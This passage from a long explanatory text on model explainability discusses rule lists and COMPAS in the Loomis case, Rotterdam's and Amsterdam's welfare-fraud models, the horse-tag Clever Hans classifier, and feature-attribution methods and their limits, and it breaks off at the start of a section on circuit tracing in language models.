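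Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if they can understand its rules but the rules rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition. A rule that predicted arrest for people whose surnames have seven letters would be easy to read, but nobody would understand why surname length should predict arrest. Simplifying a model helps with inscrutability but does not explain why its rules are as they are.

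Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge from a model's description whether it is acceptable. People can use it to recognise obviously good and bad rules, but it is little help with strange ones. The rules in the Broward list match what many people already believe, that young men and repeat offenders are dangerous, so they may accept the rules without asking how strong the evidence is.

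As a remedy, they propose documenting how people developed the model, including the options they considered and rejected. Angelino and colleagues provide much of this. They report that they changed the age groups, tested race, and left out the current charge because the records did not consistently show the most serious one. With this information the lawyer can argue about the age cutoff at 20, which the model's four lines do not explain.

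### Other lists that fit about as well

Angelino and colleagues also published lists that CORELS found with other settings, and these give different predictions for the same people. The table applies four lists to three people, none of whom has a juvenile record. Each list predicts no arrest for anyone who meets none of its conditions.

| Conditions for predicting arrest | Man, 20, no priors | Woman, 20, no priors | Man, 23, two priors |
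|---|---|---|---|
| Male and 18–20; or 21–23 with 2–3 priors; or more than 3 priors (the printed list) | Arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Male and 18–20; or 21–22 with 2–3 priors; or more than 3 priors | Arrest | No arrest | No arrest |
| Under 25 with 2–3 priors; or more than 3 priors | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Male with a juvenile record; or more than 3 priors | No arrest | No arrest | No arrest |

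The third list uses only age and prior offences, and Angelino and colleagues found that its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, CORELS chose the fourth list for five of the ten training sets. It would have chosen a three-rule list if one had been more accurate by over a percentage point, so on those five sets the fourth list's accuracy is within a point of the second's.

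Rudin calls the set of models that predict a given dataset about equally well a "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. She thinks these sets are often large, because many different patterns can fit a limited amount of data. A large and varied set probably contains some models that people can read, which is how she explains why accurate simple models are so often available.

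The same fact weakens the claim that the first rule is "the reason" for detaining the man of 20. It is the reason in the sense that the court used the printed list and this rule produced the prediction. But the data do not meaningfully favour this list over the third, which would have given him the opposite prediction. Rudin accepts that the data alone cannot identify a single best model when the models are purely predictive. She regards this as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. However, the choice may decide whether the defendant goes to jail, and being easy to read is not a good enough reason for it. A court that preferred the first list to the third would have to explain why it wanted a rule about sex that it did not need for accuracy.

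Many legal limits are arguably arbitrary in the same way, but this rule differs from a speed limit because the man of 20 cannot change his age or sex. A speed limit of 30 may be no better supported than one of 35, and a driver who does 33 has still broken the law, but drivers can find out the limit and slow down.

Although their predictions differ for some people, all four lists predict arrest for a person with five prior offences, so that prediction does not depend on which list the court adopted. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list that is nearly as good as the best. A reviewer could use such a collection to check how many lists make the same prediction for a particular defendant. That count would be a useful addition to the trace, because a prediction that half the lists reverse is poor support for detention.

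### What Eric Loomis could not see

COMPAS gave defendants much less to examine. It is a black box because its developer, Northpointe, keeps it secret. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if Northpointe published it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the consequences in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, all indicating high risk, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history,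 his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences included six years of initial confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of COMPAS because its workings were secret, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly used his sex as a factor.

The court rejected the appeal. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence because other factors independently supported that sentence. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court thought it sufficient that Loomis could see and challenge the scores, although he could not examine how COMPAS calculated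 them. The court also held that including sex made the tool more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

The court did require warnings. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported that judges must be told that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minorities as high-risk, and that nobody had yet tested it in Wisconsin. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* adds that judges may not use a score to justify a longer or shorter sentence. A judge can learn from these warnings to be cautious about every score, but not whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

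With the formula, Loomis could have recalculated his scores, found out whether any mistake in his answers had affected them, and seen what they would have been for a woman. He could also have checked whether the same offences had counted against him twice, since the judge cited both his criminal history and his score, and COMPAS draws partly on a defendant's criminal file. Rudin's analysis suggests that COMPAS does not depend heavily on criminal history, but neither Loomis nor the judge could check this.

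Disclosing the formula would not have answered all of Loomis's objections. His expert witness, David Thompson, told the sentencing court that it did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A formula need not contain that information, which belongs in the kind of record that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep. Disclosure also would not have met Loomis's demand for an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and does not predict how likely that particular person is to reoffend. The Broward list also compares people with groups, so a defendant who had read all of it could still make Loomis's argument.

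## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and its hundreds of decision trees

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Loomis never saw the formula behind his risk scores, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained Rotterdam's trained model and found that it applied 500 decision trees to 315 facts about each person. Each tree is easy to read, but together they are far harder to follow than the Broward list.

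The city gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1 and selected those with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000 people a year. A member of staff, not the model, decided after an interview whether someone had broken the rules, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's description of the system in the Algorithm Register. But being investigated was itself a burden. Some investigations included home visits in which officials reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and some people lost benefits over small errors. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the city was right to investigate a particular person.

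### Getting hold of the model

The reporters sent more than 100 freedom of information requests to public bodies in Europe. Of the dozens of cities they approached, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), which introduced a series published with the magazine WIRED.

The code contained instructions for training a model, but not the trees that training had produced. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) explains that without the model file, the reporters could not find out how the model scored different groups or how gender affected a score. The city withheld the file for a year, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. The reporters replied that people can hardly change their age, which was the most influential input. The dispute reached an appeal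 committee in September 2022, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. The city agreed to release the file soon afterwards.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it sent charts of each input and accidentally left the underlying records in the charts' code. The records did not include names, postcodes or whether investigators had found a violation in each case.

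### How 500 trees produce one score

Rotterdam trained the model on data about people it had already investigated, each labelled by whether investigators had found a violation, deliberate or accidental. The training method, gradient boosting, builds trees one after another. The first tree makes a rough prediction for everyone. The algorithm then calculates the error for each person and builds a second tree to predict these errors. It adds a small part of the second tree's output to the total, recalculates the errors, and repeats the process with each new tree. Every tree after the first therefore corrects the ones before it, unlike the trees in a random forest, which each predict the answer separately.

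To score a new person, the program follows that person's path to the end of each of the 500 trees, adds up the numbers there, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Each number may be tiny. *rotterdam risk scores*, which presents an online copy of the model, shows one real tree. In that tree, a hypothetical recipient who had a child before the age of 17.5 and has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days gets 0.0066 after a few more tests.

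Three invented trees show what can happen when such numbers add up:

- Tree 1 adds 3 points for anyone with children.
- Tree 2 adds 5 points for anyone with money problems.
- Tree 3 subtracts 4 points for anyone with both.

The first two trees together give a parent with money problems 8 points. If such parents broke the rules less often than a score of 8 implies, the third tree lowers their score to 4. Parents without money problems score 3, people with money problems but no children score 5, and people with neither children nor money problems score 0.

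Suppose a mother with money problems scores 4. Having children raises her score by 3 in tree 1 and lowers it by 4 in tree 3, so she scores 1 point less than she would without them. For a parent without money problems, having children raises the score by 3. A reviewer who read only tree 1 would correctly see that having children added 3 points there, but would wrongly conclude that it raised the mother's total score. No single path explains the score, because the effect of each path depends on how the other trees score the same facts. Rotterdam's trees contain up to nine tests each, so the whole model may contain as many as 4,500 tests.

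*rotterdam risk scores* also prints the tests that one example record met, as a single sentence with well over a hundred clauses beginning with "because". The sentence ends with a score of 0.6661, but it does not show how much any test mattered or whether it raised or lowered the score. One clause gives the person's age as between 47.5 and 64.5. Lighthouse Reports found that scores fall with age, so meeting this test may well have lowered the score.

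In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent commission advising on the Rotterdam case for the foundation Algorithm Audit considered what the city could write to a recipient instead. In its example letter, the city tells the recipient how many trees selected them because of their age and how many because of their living arrangements. The commission thought this too complicated for citizens and said it made objecting practically impossible. It recommended simpler methods, which would let the city write that it selected someone because their age was between two limits and they lived in a certain type of household.

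The letter with the tree count would also be inaccurate, because each boosted tree adds to or subtracts from a person's score instead of voting on whom to select. One tree that adds 3 points outweighs twenty that each subtract 0.1.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

A feature attribution summarises the trees more accurately. For boosted models, analysts usually calculate Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

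The calculation starts with a comparison group and its average score. It gives everyone in the group the recipient's values, one input at a time, and records how far each change moves the average. The size of each movement depends on the order of the changes, so an input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

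Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the group's average score when its members are given the recipient's values for the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i*.

A Shapley calculation can compare the mother who scores 4 with people who have neither children nor money problems, whose average score is 0. If the calculation changes children first, the average rises from 0 to 3, and adding money problems then raises it to 4. If it changes money problems first, the average rises to 5, and adding children then lowers it to 4. The Shapley value of having children is the average of +3 and −1, which is +1. The value of money problems is the average of +5 and +1, which is +3. The two values add up to the 4-point difference between her score and the group's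 average.

Other comparison groups give different answers for the same mother and the same trees:

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Value of having children | Value of money problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither children nor money problems | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Money problems but no children | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Children but no money problems | 3 | 0 | +1 |

All three rows are correct. The first explains why she ranks above people with neither characteristic. The second is more relevant if she suspects that the city penalised her for being a parent, because it compares her with people who have the same money problems but no children, and shows that having children lowered her score. A letter that gave her Shapley values without naming the comparison group could easily mislead her.

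A real comparison group contains different kinds of people, and Shapley values average over them, so the values depend on who is in the group. Rotterdam's training records, for example, contained far too few young people and far too many rule-breakers to represent all 30,000 recipients. Using those records as the comparison group could therefore produce considerably different attributions from using all recipients.

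With 315 inputs, there are more than 10⁹⁴ possible sets of inputs, so programs either sample some of the orders or use the structure of the trees as a shortcut. Changing inputs separately can also create impossible people, such as a parent with no children. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies between Rotterdam's inputs and accounted for them in its own tests.

### What the reporters read and what they tested

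The reporters learned a lot by reading, mostly from the material around the trees. The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 measures relating to language. One of these recorded the language a person spoke as a number, and the city admitted that it did not know what 0 meant, although it appeared in many records. The code included a test for whether the model selected people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. Only 52 people in the training records, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with almost 7% of recipients. Yet in the city's own evaluation, age was by far the most important input.

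Access to the inputs also exposed an error in the public record. According to the automatic English translation of the Algorithm Register, the algorithm did not process information such as age or health status, but its inputs include age and the number of days a person has had physical problems.

Some risks were visible from the list of inputs alone. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by Rotterdam's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), used the benefit fraud algorithm as an example of how a lack of ethical awareness could lead to biased outcomes. The report identified fluency in Dutch as an input that might cause discrimination, but the list could not show how large the effect was.

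To measure such effects, the reporters made two copies of the training records, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the model's scores. They counted a score as high-risk if it would have been in the top tenth of scores for the original records. The model rated the women high-risk 1.25 times as often as the men. When they gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other, the ratio was about 2.2.

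Parenthood shows why the reporters needed the altered copies. In the original records, the high-risk group contained almost 1.7 times as many parents as their share of the data would suggest. When the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, that ratio was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The reporters also changed several facts together and found that the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

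Lighthouse Reports says it took the algorithm apart "from the inside out" instead of analysing its outputs. That is true of what it learned about the inputs, the code and the training data. But its results about women, parents and migrants are pedagogical explanations, because they describe how the outputs change when the inputs are altered. Anyone able to submit thousands of invented people to the model could have obtained these results without examining its trees. The reporters needed the model file for these results only because the city offered no other way to submit such records.

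These results are averages, and an individual recipient's score may respond differently. Lighthouse Reports calls the model "highly non-linear" and warns that parenthood might affect a man's score and a woman's in very different ways. A reviewer would have to change the gender in a particular woman's record to find out whether it affected her score. During the investigation, recipients used European data protection law to request their scores and inputs. A reviewer with those inputs and the model file could run this test on any of their records.

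Neither method showed whether the model's selections were justified. Without the labels, the reporters could not check whether groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Even with the labels, this check would have been unreliable, because the city had chosen many of the people in the training data through anonymous tips or by investigating particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered violations more often than the group investigations did, and more of the tips were about women, the model would learn to treat being a woman as a sign of rule-breaking.

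The strongest evidence against the selections came from the city's own evaluation, which found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases. If the model's rate was 50% higher, or about 32%, then about 68% of the people it selected had not broken a rule.

### Are boosted trees intelligible?

Zerilli puts boosted trees in his middle grade, intelligible, and a trained person can inspect Rotterdam's model tree by tree. But he also ties intelligibility to linearity, and Rotterdam's model is not linear. In a linear model, having children adds the same 3 points to everybody's score, so someone who understands each part understands the whole. A boosted model is a simple sum of its trees, but the effect of an input, which is what a reviewer wants to know, can vary with the other inputs.

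Zerilli could drop the tie to linearity, but then "intelligible" would mean little more than that the parts are legible. Or he could keep it and move Rotterdam's model down to his lowest grade, merely tractable. The second choice fits the reporters' experience better. They had all 500 trees and still had to run experiments to find out how being a parent affected people's scores. Reading the trees did help them design the experiments. They tested exact values, such as 100 days at an address, because a range might have fallen on both sides of a tree's cut-off.

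The difficulty comes from trees that combine several inputs, which boosting does not require. An explainable boosting machine is also a sum of many small trees, but each tree uses only one input or, if the designers allow it, a pair. The trees that use only income therefore merge into a single curve showing how many points each income level adds. In the invented example, trees 1 and 2 would each have their own entry. Tree 3 would either be absent or appear as a combined entry for children and money problems.

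### Amsterdam's readable alternative

Amsterdam used an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which the city eventually abandoned. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

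Lighthouse Reports found that the model had only 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's gender or racial background. The system used records of addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. If an application scored above 0.56, the city sent it for investigation. An applicant with access to the model could have seen what each input contributed to the score and checked the total.

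Reading the curves could not show how often the model was wrong about different groups. For that, the city tried its first version on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the model's errors in several ways:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
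| Share of all applicants that the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rates differ between groups, improving one measure generally makes another worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

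To reduce the gap, the city retrained the model and changed how much each past record counted. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it counted those from applicants with Western nationalities more heavily and the rest less. Among those that had not, it did the reverse. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost the same rate, but full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before.

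From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on all incoming applications, with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations went up instead of down, and those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

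These figures need some caution. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. It also could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

The reporters think the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but they found the reversed bias harder to explain. The model's 15 inputs and their curves could show how it scored each applicant, but not why its mistakes fell on different people that summer, because that also depended on who applied and what the investigators found.

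An applicant would have found the threshold hard to judge. The meaning of a score of 0.56 depends on how many applications actually need investigating. More than half of the training records had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people under the old process. If the labels divided the training records equally, 7% were the true rate among new applicants, and the two populations were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that an application needs investigating, rather than the better than even chance it suggests. The points for the applicant's 15 inputs would be the same whether the chance was 56% or 9%.

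## An image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag

An applicant in Amsterdam could have checked what each of 15 inputs added to her score, because inputs such as income and assets mean something on their own. But knowing that one of the 172,800 pixels in a 480-by-360 photograph is dark green doesn't tell anyone whether the photograph shows a horse. Researchers therefore explain image classifiers with relevance maps, which colour each pixel according to its share of the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used these maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* to discover that a classifier was recognising many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

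### The tag in the corner

The model was a Fisher vector classifier, which has no layers of neurons. It measures the edges in many small patches of a picture, compares them with 256 typical patterns, and summarises the comparison in a long list of numbers. It does this for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, such as the bottom third. A linear model with the same form as the lending formula then turns this list into a score. Because its inputs are statistics about edges, a reviewer would learn nothing from reading its weights. Lipton had this kind of model in mind when he denied that simple arithmetic makes a model decomposable.

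The classifier learned from part of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. On the test photographs, it recognised horses about as well as a neural network. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above others, was 80.5 out of 100, compared with 81.6 for the network.

In one example, the network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures, which came from the same online archive. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags. The tags were in both the training and test pictures, so relying on them improved the classifier's test results.

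Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the tag mattered by editing the pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it labelled a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added the tag. By contrast, removing the tag had almost no effect on the network's output.

The unedited horse picture shows why a reviewer might want a map even when a decision is correct. An audit of the classifier's results would have counted that picture as a success, although adding the same tag to a picture of a car could make the classifier label it a horse.

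Most horse pictures had no tag, and the classifier recognised many of those in other ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's maps by similarity, which they call spectral relevance analysis. One group of maps highlighted horses with riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. The tag produced two more groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A reviewer therefore needs the map for the picture in dispute, because saying in general that the classifier uses tags would be false for most pictures.

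The classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Relying on water is easier to defend than relying on a photographer's tag, since boats are usually on water. A person has to decide whether the classifier should have used the water, because the map shows only that it did.

### The network's own mistake

The network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with related categories such as zebras, and then on a later edition of PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this earlier training helped it recognise the animals themselves. Its success with horses therefore does not show that neural networks avoid such shortcuts.

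The network also had its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures this often produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the pictures with random noise instead, the network's aeroplane scores fell.

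The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye, but noticed the problem only after grouping them. The maps had highlighted the bands all along, but blue sky around an aeroplane probably did not look suspicious. A reviewer with a single map could easily make the same mistake.

### How relevance propagation divides an output

The maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Like deep Taylor decomposition, which Zerilli and colleagues cited and which gives some of its rules a theoretical basis, it works back from the output to the pixels. It divides each neuron's relevance among the parts that feed it, in proportion to what each part contributed:

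R_i = Σ_j (z_ij ÷ Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

*R_j* is the relevance of neuron *j*, and *z_ij* is the contribution of part *i* to that neuron, usually the part's value multiplied by the connecting weight. Each step keeps total relevance the same, so the inputs' shares add up to the output.

A network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, 2a + b)

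h₂ = max(0, a − b)

output = 0.5h₁ + 3h₂

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, then h₁ is 4, h₂ is 0 and the output is 2. All of this output comes from h₁, and *a* and *b* each contributed 2 to h₁, so each input receives a share of 1.

If *a* rises to 3 and *b* stays at 2, then h₁ is 8, h₂ is 1 and the output is 4 + 3 = 7. The method divides the 4 from h₁ in the ratio 6 to 2, which gives *a* a share of 3 and *b* a share of 1. Since h₂ is 3 − 2, the method divides the 3 from h₂ in the ratio 3 to −2, which adds 9 to the share for *a* and −6 to the share for *b*. The totals are 12 for *a* and −5 for *b*.

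Input *b* and all the weights are the same in both cases, but *b*'s share changes from 1 to −5 because the larger value of *a* activates h₂, through which *b* lowers the output. As in the network that offset missed payments against savings, an input's share cannot be read from the weights alone.

The shares also depend on the rule for dividing relevance. One common variant ignores negative contributions:

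| Inputs | Output | Shares of *a* and *b*, all contributions | Shares of *a* and *b*, positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| a = 3, b = 2 | 7 | 12 and −5 | 6 and 1 |

In the second row, the first rule gives *b* a negative score and the second gives it a positive one, although each rule's scores add up to 7. Setting *b* to zero would raise the output to 12, so the first rule describes *b*'s effect better here. A reviewer who receives a map needs to know which rule produced it.

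The method also works on models without neurons. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) extended it to Fisher vector classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers*. For these models, it spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the maps coarser than those for a neural network.

### What a single neuron stands for

Relevance propagation gives every neuron a share, but it can be used without knowing what the neurons represent. A reviewer might still hope for an explanation such as "the neuron for manes was active". Some neurons do have a clear meaning, such as h₂ in the small network, which measures how far *a* exceeds *b*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the example of a curve detector, a component of an image network that responds to pictures containing a curve.

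Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say this happens because a network encodes more properties than it has neurons, so the properties share neurons. A property then corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons, or a "direction" in the space of possible activities.

Suppose a network has two neurons for three properties. Wheels activate the first neuron, grass activates the second, and fur activates both. The first neuron's activity alone does not show whether a picture contains wheels or fur. The activity of both neurons does, except when wheels and grass appear together, because a car on a meadow produces the same pattern as fur. If the training data contain few such pictures, the network loses little accuracy by sharing its neurons.

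An engineer can find which test pictures activate a neuron most strongly and how switching it off changes the output. Neither finding proves that the neuron responds to nothing else, so a reviewer should be wary of an explanation that names a neuron after the pictures that activate it. Researchers looking for a more reliable description study patterns across neurons and the circuits that connect them.

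### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map may have little to do with what the network learned, even if it convincingly traces the outline of a horse. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

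Maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation follows the output's slopes back through the network and discards negative ones on the way. Maps of the plain slopes did change, as did those from ordinary GradCAM. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Even an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

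The experiments apply indirectly to relevance propagation. In networks like the small one above, its basic rule gives the same shares as multiplying each input by the output's slope. When *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the slopes are 4 and −2.5, and the products are again 12 and −5. Adebayo and colleagues tested this product on a picture of a bird. The bird's shape remained visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative shares broke down almost immediately.

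The input's shape stays visible in the map because each pixel's share is calculated by multiplying by the pixel's value. A pixel with a value of zero gets no share whatever the weights are, so a map of a white digit on a black background will trace the digit even if the network's weights are random. Someone who looks only at the shape could mistake that map for a good explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. The results probably differ because a picture of a single object gives any method, good or bad, little else to highlight.

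### When a share does not predict the effect of a change

Reviewers who use a share to predict the effect of changing an input can be wrong. In the small network, when *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, *b* has a share of 1 in an output of 2. Setting *b* to zero activates h₂ and raises the output to 4, instead of lowering it to 1 as the share would suggest.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a similar problem affects a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. Shapley values, which came up in the Rotterdam case, meet both conditions.

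These conditions can hide what a reviewer wants to know. For example, two lenders both award no points for an income of zero and 3 points for an income of 50,000. The first lender's points rise steadily with income, but the second's peak at 40,000 and then fall. Any complete method that uses an income of zero as its baseline must give an applicant earning 50,000 a share of +3 for income at both lenders. But a small pay rise would help this applicant at the first lender and hurt them at the second.

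Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such shares may be no better than random guessing for telling whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result: it applies to any method of reading the shares that has to work for every model in the class. Someone who knows that a model is linear can rely on them. But the researchers also found that the shares failed on average across eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, much as the Rotterdam reporters did.

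Relevance propagation divides up the whole output rather than its difference from a comparison group, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it. The recommendation is still sensible, as the small network's jump from 2 to 4 shows.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model's maps and reported that the maps changed considerably, as they should. Other recent work has described problems that the test cannot detect.

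Equally good networks can produce different maps. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study, compared networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity and differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. All of them were accurate, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52, and only 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal rhythm.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. If two equally accurate models use the same two inputs, but one relies more on the first input and the other on the second, any single ranking that puts one input above the other is wrong for one of the models. The computer check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't show how often real models meet them.

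A reviewer faces the same problem here as with the Broward rule lists. Even a correct account of how the network reached its decision does not explain why the decision should rest on that network's grounds rather than those of an equally accurate one.

Another problem affects the search for irrelevant grounds. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a model may need an input that is unrelated to what it predicts. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model may use age to correct the reading. Suppose it computes

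score = blood pressure − (age ÷ 2) − 100

An 80-year-old with a pressure of 150 and a 40-year-old with a pressure of 130 both score 10. Age contributes −40 to the first patient's score and −20 to the second's, although the disease is equally common at both ages. A doctor who knew that age was unrelated to the disease might reject the score as a mistake, but subtracting for age makes it more accurate.

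Haufe and colleagues report that relevance propagation, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to such inputs. They conclude that a high share of importance for a protected characteristic does not necessarily mean that the model "uses" it. That wording understates the model's dependence on age, because changing the age alone changes the score. A law that prohibited age as an input would still apply. However, the high share does not show that the model treats old age as a sign of disease.

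The horse classifier's tag was associated with the label and was not a correction of this kind. The researchers had looked through the collection and found that the tags appeared distinctively on horse pictures. The car experiment showed that the tag could change the output, and the search explained why the classifier had learned to use it.

### Reviewing a decision with a map

Similar shortcuts occur in medicine. According to a 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, hospital identifiers and scanner properties have influenced medical imaging models. If a map highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, a reviewer can ask someone to cover the marker and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes and the marker has no medical meaning, the reviewer has good reason to disregard the model's diagnosis. The patient may still be ill, just as the tagged picture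 did show a horse.

A map that highlights the patient's lung is much weaker evidence in the model's favour because, like the maps of Rudin's husky, it does not show how the model uses the highlighted pixels. The heart study describes the same difficulty with recordings, where a highlighted wave could matter because of its height, shape or timing. In the X-ray, the model might be responding to a shadow on the lung or to the texture that a particular scanner gives the whole image, including the lung. Someone would have to test the model on X-rays from other scanners to tell these apart.

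## A language model's internal steps for adding two numbers

Following the steps between the pixels and the diagnosis would make it easier to tell whether a model had responded to a shadow on the lung or to a scanner's texture. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing such steps in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

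A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Each token has a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and layers of neurons process each list separately. As in image networks, most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so knowing which ones are active would explain little.

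### Training a readable replacement

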